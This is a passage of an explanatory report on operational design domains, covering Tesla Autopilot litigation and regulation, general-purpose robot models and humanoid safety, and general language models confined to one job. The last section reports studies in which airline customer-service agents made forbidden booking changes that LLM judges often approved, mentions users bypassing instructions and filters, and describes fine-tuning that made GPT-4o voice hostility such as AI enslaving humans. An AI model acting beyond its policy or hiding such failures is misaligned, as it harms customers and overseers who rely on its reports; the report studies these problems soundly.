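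The monthly crash count looks more encouraging. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month, and 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or about four a month. But the cars received the update at different times, some crash reports had probably not arrived, and NHTSA called its count preliminary. To find out whether the update reduced crashes, it asked Tesla for the miles driven each week on Autopilot with and without the update.

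When NHTSA engineers tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. On cars already sold, the new setting for accidental overrides was off unless the owner turned it on, and a driver could turn it off again while driving. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" as one subject to investigate.

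A domain includes road conditions as well as the roads themselves. Nearly a third of the 467 crashes happened on wet roads, in conditions that NHTSA describes as outside Tesla's recommendations. Limiting the system to a map of approved highways would not have prevented these crashes unless the car also recognised that the road was slippery, which driverless haul trucks had trouble with too.

### The Key Largo verdict

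In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash. The jury put the harm to Benavides' estate and Angulo at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million was about $43 million. Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times that share, which would reduce its total from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is three times the full $129 million, so it would not affect the award.

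Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, arguing that driver error, not the car's design, caused the crash (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). The appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

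The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also backs Tesla and objects to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the court accepts that argument, a manufacturer may be able to avoid enforcing its system's declared domain as long as most of its competitors do the same.

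The verdict matters economically because enforcing a domain makes a product less useful to its buyer, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The $243 million verdict comes to about $120 for each of the two million recalled cars, which a manufacturer could absorb. If all 13 fatal crashes led to verdicts of that size, the cost would be about $3.2 billion, or nearly $1,600 per car. A manufacturer that expected this would itself have a strong reason to restrict the system.

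### What the crash reports leave out

Nobody can tell from the national crash data how much an enforced domain helps. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which automation was in use at the time or just before. In May 2026, the association of officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada asked NHTSA to add a question to the form about whether an automated driving system was inside or outside its operational design domain. The association's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that this information helps show whether a crash reflects a design defect, a deployment decision or an operator's failure, and that manufacturers already have it.

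To judge whether driving outside the declared domain is more dangerous, researchers need to know how many crashes and how many miles occurred inside and outside it. Crash reports can't supply their part of this without an extra item recording whether each crash happened outside the domain. Suppose manufacturers report 100 crashes, 30 of them outside. If 30% of the miles were also outside, the crash rate per mile was the same as inside. If only 5% were, the rate was about eight times as high.

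The reports also can't be used to compare cars that enforce their domain with cars that don't. Tesla learns about crashes automatically through its cars' mobile connections, but mostly only when an airbag or a similar device goes off, which happens in 18% of crashes reported to the police. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to tell them. A company that hears about fewer crashes will look safer, so NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of rates.

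These data also leave out crashes that happen when a system won't engage and the driver continues by hand, because automation was not in use. A fair test would compare all crashes of similar cars, including those with automation switched off.

The reports have also become less complete. NHTSA's revised order requires companies to report a less serious crash of an automated vehicle only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage and the vehicle either hit something or was the only one involved. AAMVA warns that this could hide a vehicle's repeated failures to avoid being hit.

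As worded, the proposed item covers automated driving systems but not driver assistance, so it would miss a crash like the one in Williston. Manufacturers would also judge for themselves whether a crash happened outside the declared domain, which can be debatable, as it was when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes on roads that were on their maps.

### Making the declared domain binding

The most direct proposal is the Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced on 17 December 2025. The bill would require manufacturers to define each system's ODD, send the definition to NHTSA, publish it and ensure that the system does not operate outside it, according to congress.wiki. It applies to "driving automation systems", a term that in SAE International's usage includes driver assistance such as Autopilot. The Senate referred the bill to a committee the day it was introduced, and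 the site lists no progress since.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a rival bill, goes further but covers only Levels 3 to 5, so it would not apply to Autopilot. It would require a safety case that completely describes the ODD, and the system would have to detect when conditions fall outside that domain and respond properly. Crash reports would have to state whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, as AAMVA wants. Manufacturers would also report their total miles every quarter, but not how many were driven outside the domain, so researchers would have only part of the data they need.

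A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and it was still in committee that summer. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The industry's attitude to rules depends on who would enforce them. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), the SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. A group representing Waymo and other companies supports the bill, while unions oppose it. Under the bill, manufacturers would certify their own safety cases, Smart Cities Dive reports. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress it had "grave concerns" about the bill's broad assertion of federal authority (Brooks, 2026).

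Outside the United States, the UN regulation adopted in June 2026 also covers automated driving, not driver assistance. In July, the Trump administration was working on rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Even the Stay in Your Lane Act would let the manufacturer define the system's domain. Tesla might try to comply by declaring that Autopilot's domain was every road with clear lane markings. But it would then be publicly stating that it had designed the system for roads with crossing traffic, which would be hard to defend in court after a crash like the one at Williston.

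## General-purpose robot models

A driver can use Tesla's Autopilot on a road it wasn't meant for, but it can only drive. A general-purpose robot model is much less limited in what it can do. The same software can fold shirts, make espresso and slice a zucchini with a knife. If one model can run many machines and do many jobs, owners may have less reason to buy a machine built for one job.

### From camera images to motor commands

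A robot foundation model is a neural network that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs motor commands. Engineers train it mainly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, so it learns to produce the commands a person gave in a similar situation.

Such recordings are slow and expensive to make. In 2023 many laboratories pooled theirs in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment, which holds more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The laboratories hoped that skills would carry over from one kind to another, according to the Toyota Research Institute study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025).

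By 2026 some skills did carry over. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters, most of them taken from a Google model that had already learned from images and text. When a robot peels a vegetable, the system works like this:

1. A planning model splits the task into steps and passes on the current one, such as "pick up the peeler".
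2. An image generator can draw what the cameras should show at the end of that step. It makes a new drawing when the step changes or after four seconds.
3. π0.7 combines the text and drawings with up to four camera views, including a few seconds of history, and produces 50 motor commands. On most of the robots, that is one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and π0.7 then produces a new batch from fresh images.

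Pooled recordings vary in quality, and a network that imitates all of them tends to average good and bad technique. Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained with these labels kept improving as the engineers added slower and sloppier recordings, while models trained without the labels could get worse.

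The engineers then had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced remote operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators made only 30 attempts in total, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and they would probably have improved with practice.

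### General models against specialists

π0.7 roughly matched specialist models that Physical Intelligence had trained separately for espresso, box folding and laundry, and it completed more boxes and difficult laundry per hour. But its training data included recordings of those specialists at work. When the engineers left out all recordings of robots working by themselves during evaluations, π0.7 did considerably worse. The general model therefore inherited some of its skill from specialists that somebody had to train first.

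The Toyota study is a more careful comparison. The team trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They then ran blind comparisons on real robots, with 1,800 trials in total and 50 for each combination of task, model and condition. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, so that differences would show.

After fine-tuning (extra training) on a single task, the general model did better overall than a specialist trained from scratch on the same task data. In simulation, it was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. It was clearly worse on one task under each set of conditions. Without fine-tuning, the general model had no such advantage. On real robots, it was indistinguishable from the specialist in five of eight comparisons and worse in three, though the TRI team later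 found an error in its data preparation that may have contributed to these results.

One of the losses was on turning a cup upside down in simulation. The fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 runs, and in 89 of those runs the robot never left its starting position. Standing still is harmless, but nobody would have predicted it from the model's results on other tasks.

Later experiments also find small or mixed differences:

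- In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), specialists did slightly better on average than models trained on several tasks. However, one training run covering 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs for a similar improvement.
- A drone-navigation model that works with many camera layouts had a 2% lower success rate than specialists trained for one layout, according to *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026).
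- On 11 simulated tasks in *HandsOn* (2026), the single-task method succeeded 9.9% of the time, seven general models between 22.7% and 34.5%, and an eighth 9.3%. The general models may have won because they were larger or had more prior training, not because they learned several tasks together.

General models therefore seem to be nearly as accurate as specialized ones, and generality often helps when conditions change. But all these tests compare general models with other learned models. A warehouse owner has to compare a general robot with a purpose-built machine, such as a conveyor or one of Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, and none of the tests does that.

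### Unfamiliar rooms

Success rates fall when the task or the surroundings are new. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say they can't always tell what is new, because the training dataset is so large that it may contain something similar under another label.

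In 2026, the humanoid maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Completing a whole task is a demanding measure. If making a bed takes ten steps, a robot that gets each step right 94% of the time will finish only a little over half the beds.

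*RoboArena* (2025) compared general models on real robots across a wide range of tasks. It found that they coped well with different lighting, backgrounds and camera angles, but that their reliability still needed substantial work. Published success rates can also hide serious failures, because typical evaluations use fewer than 15 trials, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). A robot that succeeds 15 times out of 15 could still have a true failure rate of 18%.

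### Failures per hour

A success rate that looks impressive in a laboratory can be poor in a warehouse. Suppose a robot attempts 600 picks an hour, the rate at which Kiva's system could present shelves to a worker. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails six times an hour. If a person needs one minute to clear up each failure, the robot takes up six minutes of that person's time every hour.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Robots one person can look after |
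|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | half a robot |
| 90% | 60 | 1 |
| 98% | 12 | 5 |
| 99% | 6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 100 |

China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require a robot to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85%, according to Beijing Daily (2026). One of the drafters describes such figures as minimums. At 90%, a robot keeps one person busy full-time and saves no labour, so one that only just met the standards would be of little use for fast picking. It might still suit a slow job where mistakes do little harm.

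Some failures are also more disruptive than others. An arm that leaves an item on the shelf and calls for help takes up a minute of somebody's time, but one that drops a glass jar may stop the line. Factories pose further difficulties that a short demonstration may not reveal. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) mentions reflections and dust that disrupt perception, and heat and wear from continuous operation.

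Robots can do much better on a narrow job. PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks, about 285 an hour, without an error in an eight-hour factory trial, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). By the arithmetic used earlier for clean hours, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 760 tasks, or less than once every two and a half hours or so. This is close to what a factory needs, but the trial covered only one job on one day.

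### Humanoids in paid work

Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records with humanoids. Its two-legged robot, Digit, moves plastic warehouse crates onto conveyors for the logistics company GXO in Georgia. GXO was paying monthly for the service by July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

By October 2026, GXO's Digits had moved more than 100,000 totes. That is an average of about 120 a day since that article for the whole site, where Agility lists three robots. A worker at a Kiva station could pick that many items in 15 minutes, though a tote is heavier than most items. The robots may be slow or run only a few hours a day, and outsiders can't tell which because neither company has published the hours or the hourly rate. Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task", which excludes any time the robots were not working.

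Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month for its next model, Digit 5, plus $25,000 for installation, or to sell it for about $200,000 plus installation and yearly fees, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). The investment firm Dynamo estimates that the monthly fee matches the cost of warehouse labour if the robot works about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day. This estimate implies a labour cost of about $26 an hour and seems to assume that the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would have to run for 660 of the roughly 730 hours in a month to match the cost of labour.

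GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. But it is adding Digits at two more sites in early 2027. GXO also plans to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

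Agility is far from profitable. It had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Its $300 million order book is a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots. The contract depends on milestones, and the robot is still in development, according to ION Analytics. The buyer is a related party, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than an unrelated buyer's would be.

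Other general robots are also at an early stage. Robot.com has placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). One at a golf course in New York loads food into delivery robots. The head of LinkerBot estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are really working and most of the rest were bought for entertainment.

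For now, Digit must be kept apart from people, like Amazon's shelf-carrying robots. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that every current Digit works in a cage or a separate zone because it can't yet detect people. Agility has presented Digit 5 as a robot that won't need a cage, according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). Until Digit 5 is in use, customers get a humanoid robot that does one job behind a barrier.

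### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

When someone lifts the cover over a rotating blade, the safest response is to cut the power and apply a brake, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. If a rigid pole 1.75 metres tall, about the height of a person, falls over, its tip hits the ground at roughly 26 kilometres an hour. A humanoid's knees might buckle and slow the fall, but a worker standing next to it could still be badly hurt.

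The robot therefore has to keep balancing until it reaches a stable position, such as kneeling or sitting. That takes working motors, sensors, software and a charged battery. China's standards call for a humanoid to update its readings of its own posture at least 200 times a second, and a safe stop would depend on those updates continuing. The balance software would have to meet the same safety integrity level as the stop itself. Engineers can't avoid this requirement by adding a small separate device like the haul truck's emergency stop, because simply cutting the power would make the robot fall.

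Moving slowly doesn't solve the problem either. The Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. A robot could stop within a few centimetres at that speed, but it can still fall across more than a metre and a half of floor. A fence set back by the robot's height would protect people outside it. A broad wheeled base would keep the robot upright without power, but the robot couldn't climb stairs.

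Existing standards don't fully cover these robots. ISO explains in its proposal for a new standard that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and a third doesn't apply in industry. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. It had become a committee draft by June 2026.

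The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", in ISO's words. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a robot that makes beds in a home. A second part will deal with the applications in which companies use the robots.

New Market Pitch expects ratification of a dedicated international standard to take another three to four years. Makers hope to put humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026). Early customers would then have no such standard to rely on and would bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, as AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out.

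### What a general robot saves and what it adds

The clearest saving is in programming. A skilled engineer used to need many months to develop a new robot application, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AI can shorten this greatly. Toyota Research Institute (2025) says the humanoid Atlas can learn new skills without anyone writing new code.

General models also need less data for each new task. The Toyota study found that, once fine-tuned, they could match specialists with fewer demonstrations. Physical Intelligence now sells a service based on this advantage, in which customers upload recordings of their own task, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company had no revenue yet in October 2026 (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026), so the size of the saving remains uncertain.

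Retooling should become cheaper too. GXO and Apptronik have tried Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks, and a warehouse could move such a robot between tasks as demand changes, unlike a fixed conveyor. The saving is smaller as long as each new workplace needs its own safety cage.

General-purpose hardware costs more. The hypothetical bookseller in Kiva's example could justify spending $10,000 to $30,000 per robot in 2008 prices, including each robot's share of the rest of the system. A Digit 5 costs about $200,000 before fees. Someone also has to clear up the robot's failures, and the cost of doing so depends heavily on whether its success rate is 98% or 99.9%.

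The more jobs a robot does, the more testing it needs. At 600 picks an hour, a robot takes five hours to make the 3,000 faultless picks needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. Testing 50 jobs this way takes 250 hours, and Physical Intelligence plans to update its models rapidly, which would mean starting the tests again after each update. These tests cover only dropped or missed items, and showing that the robot won't injure anyone takes far longer.

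A general model also makes it easier to widen a robot's domain without doing this work. Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 was much better than earlier models at following instructions that contradicted its training, such as putting dishes in the trash. A supervisor may soon be able to give a laundry robot a new job by typing a sentence. Any rule that kept the robot to laundry would then be inconvenient whenever another job needed doing.

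So far, general models mostly make narrow robots cheaper to develop. Physical Intelligence's customers fine-tune its models for particular jobs, and Robot.com is working with the company on a custom model for its own machines. A $200,000 humanoid with no published speed is unlikely to replace a purpose-built machine that does one job all day. General robots are more likely to find a market in jobs that are too small or change too often to justify their own machine, where they would compete mainly with people.

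## General language models confined to one job

Physical Intelligence's customers fine-tune a general robot model for one job. Software companies do much the same with general language models. The assistant on an airline's website may run on the same model that other firms use to write code or summarise contracts. The airline adds written instructions, filters that screen messages, a few tools for looking up and changing bookings, and permissions that limit which records those tools can reach.

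Developers build narrow products on general language models largely because customers are unpredictable. Somebody changing a flight may mention a funeral, a visa problem or a pet, and a model trained on a broad range of text can usually handle it. The developer can describe the job in a few pages of plain English instead of collecting thousands of training examples, and can change it by editing those pages. Using one model for everything also sacrifices little quality. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares leading models on 14 benchmarks. No model has the top score on all of them, but the best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averages 97.6% of the top score on each.

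The airline's assistant can still write a sonnet or debug a program, so only barriers and rules keep it to airline work.

### An airline agent's barriers and rules

*τ-bench* (2024) is a test for such agents. One language model acts as the customer-service agent and another simulates the customer, while a written policy limits what the agent may do to a database of bookings. In the airline part of its successor, τ²-bench, the agent has 14 tools, which *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists. With them it can search flights, look up customers and reservations, book, change and cancel trips, send certificates, do arithmetic and transfer the customer to a human.

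The model produces only text. When that text is a valid tool call, ordinary software carries it out, so the agent can't change anything it has no tool for. This limit is a barrier because it holds whatever the model writes, whereas other limits exist only in the policy document.

| Restriction on the agent | What enforces it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change records only through the tools | The agent has no other connection to the database | Barrier |
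| Charge only a payment method in the customer's profile | The booking software returns an error | Barrier |
| Charge for the right number of bags | The written policy | Rule |
| Cancel only bookings that qualify | The written policy | Rule |
| Keep to airline business | Instructions, perhaps with a filter | Rule |

The free baggage allowance, for example, depends on the customer's membership status and cabin class. The agent must work out this allowance and enter how many bags to charge for. The booking software accepts that number even if it is wrong.

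A filter is often another model that classifies messages, so it can make mistakes too. Users sometimes get a general model to bypass its instructions and filters. The airline could turn more of its rules into barriers by removing tools. An agent without the cancellation tool can't cancel the wrong booking, but a human then has to handle the cancellations that customers need.

That transfer to a human is the agent's fallback. It is much safer than stopping a car on a freeway, because the booking doesn't change and the customer only has to wait.

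### How often the agent breaks its rules

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two OpenAI models from April 2025 through 90 airline and retail tasks. In 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones, the agents changed the database when the task called for no change. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be following a rule.

An airline might not notice these mistakes. Companies often have a language model read the transcripts and decide whether each conversation went well. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and the language model approved at least 10 of them, even when it was given the policy. A stronger model approved six. A simple check that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened caught all 11. But someone has to specify beforehand which requests should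 lead to a change, which a live service often can't do.

Im also tried having a second language model approve each of the agent's changes before it reached the database, but this did not significantly reduce the forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the second model turned down valid requests because the summary it was given left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

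Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had more success with a check that uses no language model while the agent is working. They used a model beforehand to translate the written policy into fixed rules, and ordinary software then compared every tool call with those rules, much as a haul truck's separate stop overrides its planner. The check reduced the agent's policy-breaking changes to airline records from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116. Permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the check seems to have stopped very little legitimate work. In retail, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

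Without the check, 66% of the airline changes broke the policy under a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes, and about 37% did under a looser reading. The original airline test also has known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Some of these faults may remain in the newer version that both studies used. Still, faulty tasks seem unlikely to explain a fall from 234 violations to three.

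Fixed rules can have defects of their own. The model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up to authenticate them, so no conversation could have got past authentication. Yu and colleagues added an automatic test for such defects, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules.

A blocked call doesn't usually end the conversation. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 study of a similar rule checker, the checker blocked calls in 68 of 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. Many of the blocked calls would have cancelled bookings that didn't qualify for cancellation or added bags that nobody had asked for.

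Software will never be able to enforce all of the policy, because it can look up a fare class but not whether a customer is really ill. *LEANGUARD* (2026), whose checks are written in the proof language Lean, covers only the "tool-enforceable subset" of the retail, airline and telecom policies, with 45 rules for 43 tools.

Checks on tool calls also don't cover what the agent tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot had given him about bereavement fares.

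### Specialists against general models

An alternative is to train a model for one field from the start. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, and it beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI's general model GPT-4 came out the same month, and within the year researchers found that it was better than BloombergGPT at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions about company reports.

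Developers now usually make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). This can work very well when the job has an unusual format. To translate laboratory safety rules, such as "do not mix with sodium hypochlorite", into checks that a robot's controller can run, Yang, Ji and colleagues built a set of 812 examples and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in *LabGuard* (2026). It scored 75.3 out of 100 at identifying which robot actions a rule covers, while a general model nine times its size scored 68.9. However, the larger model had been given no examples of the format, and scores varied by around nine points between test sets.

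Specialists can also be faster. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. They were about as accurate as the general model they came from, but used fewer than 300 words per correct answer, compared with the general model's 1,352. They may not save as much money, because providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Counted in tokens, the gap shrinks or reverses for some models, probably because Greek words break into more fragments than English ones.

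In other fields, a specialist's strongest competitor may be a cheap general model. This table compares a cheap general model with the most accurate one, using prices from *From Small to Large* (2026) for medical questions and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) for identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. The last column gives the extra cost per additional correct answer.

| Task | Cheap model, per 1,000 items | Most accurate model, per 1,000 items | Cost of each error avoided |
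|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 86.8% correct, about $0.28 | 88.3% correct, about $1.90 | about 11 cents |
| Word meanings | 92.4% correct, about $0.04 | 95.6% correct, $10.70 | about 33 cents |

A hospital would pay 11 cents to avoid a medical error, so the sevenfold difference in price hardly matters to it. A publisher labelling a billion words would pay about $35,000 with the cheap model and $10.7 million with the best one, and may well accept the cheap model's extra mistakes.

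At these prices, a specialist model can save little money. Even a medical model that cost nothing to run would save only $280 per million questions compared with the cheap general model. If it cost $10,000 to develop, it would have to answer about 36 million questions to pay for itself. Specialist models therefore make most sense when the volume is enormous, answers must be very fast, or a general model does the job badly.

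Sometimes the cheapest specialist is a set of hand-written text patterns rather than a neural network. Yang and colleagues also tried such patterns for translating the safety rules. In a simulated laboratory, the resulting checks left an unsafe-event rate of 34.2%, practically the same as the 33.8% with checks from the large general model DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Making a general model narrow

If a company could strip a model of every ability except those needed for customer service, the model would be unable to do other work, and the company would need to rely less on rules to confine it. Michaud and colleagues studied two ways to make such a narrow model: training a network on the narrow task alone, and cutting down a general network.

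For the first, they used an artificial puzzle. A network receives a string of 64 zeros and ones and has to determine whether 16 particular digits contain an odd number of ones, without being told which 16 matter. When they trained 40 networks on this puzzle alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They then trained another 40 on a mixture of this puzzle and four easier ones, each involving four of the same 16 digits. Of these, 27 learned the hard puzzle, although it made up only a fifth of their examples. The networks probably learned to solve the four small puzzles first and then only had to combine the answers.

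So a narrow skill may depend on simpler skills that a network learns in broader training. The researchers call their puzzle contrived, however, and note that many real tasks don't work this way. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a library of text to drive.

Researchers cut networks down by removing the neurons that mattered least to the task they wanted to keep, then briefly training the rest to repair the damage. In small networks that had learned two families of puzzles, this often left traces of the ability to solve the unwanted family, and further training could partly restore that ability. The results varied a lot with the network's random starting point. Training the network first with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero worked better, and the unwanted skill did not come back afterwards.

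They also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python code. Given the same amount of data, pruning produced better small models than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. But removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. If Python had its own group of neurons, random cuts should have done more damage than targeted ones. The relevant skills seem to be spread across much of the network, in neurons that other skills also use.

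One explanation for this spreading is that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it encodes each feature as a pattern across many neurons. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills in separate places. Removing all of an unwanted skill therefore damages others.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the pruned language model was smaller, but they did not test whether it had become narrower by losing its other abilities. They also question how easily a narrow model can be made as good as a general one. If a model's intelligence consists of many separate circuits, engineers should eventually be able to copy out the ones they need. If it comes from a single general method of reasoning, making such a narrow model may be much harder.

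Researchers who study "unlearning" try to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Their methods often seem to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts. This brought back other removed facts too, restoring 88% of the original accuracy.

Keeping a subject out of the training data works better. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models from scratch on text without documents about dangerous biology. The models remained poor at the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, though, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up what it was never taught. This approach also requires training a new model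 for each excluded subject, which a company building a booking assistant is unlikely to do.

Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior more easily than it removes abilities, and the changes can spread well beyond the job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples said the flawed code was for a security class.

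An airline's fine-tuning data should be much more benign. But a company that fine-tunes a model for coding and then tests only the code it writes could miss a change like this.

### An operational design domain for a general model

Even if a model stays general, its owner can at least state where it may work. To do this, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from driving. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against stated requirements. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general model for every conceivable use is as hopeless as certifying vehicles in general, so the developer should assess each intended application separately.

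Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and list what could go wrong, such as a skin-cancer classifier missing cancers on darker skin because its training data included too few images of it.

These headings should help people find hazards, but software can't measure most of what they cover while the system is running. A car can detect snow, but an airline's assistant would have to judge from a few sentences whether a question about flying with a heart condition is airline business or a request for medical advice. A later position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), adds authorisation to the domain. Authorisation is easier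 to check. In the paper's example, hospital policy bars a robot from a crowded corridor at certain hours, even though the robot can physically get through. Neither paper tests its proposal.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) point out that "prompts are not enforceable constraints", so a model's output should be only a proposal that a separate system accepts or rejects. Their work is also conceptual.

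*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies this division to laboratories where a general language model plans experiments and robots carry them out. The ODD is a set of formulas, such as "temperature minus 80 must not exceed zero", and the laboratory is inside its domain when all of them hold. For each planned action, a separate safety program locks the equipment, reads the sensors, simulates the action, and checks the whole simulation against the formulas. The robots act only after this check, and the program then confirms the result.

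Another filter corrects commands during the experiment. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80°C. If T is the current temperature, the remaining margin is h = 80 − T, and the filter might require dh/dt ≥ −0.1h, with time in minutes. The temperature may then rise by at most 2 degrees a minute at 60°C and 0.2 degrees a minute at 78°C. If the model's command would heat the reactor by 5 degrees a minute at 60°C, the filter lowers the rate to 2, the smallest correction that satisfies the formula. The filter can guarantee the limit only if the sensors are accurate and the cooling can keep up, and a runaway reaction may overwhelm the cooling.

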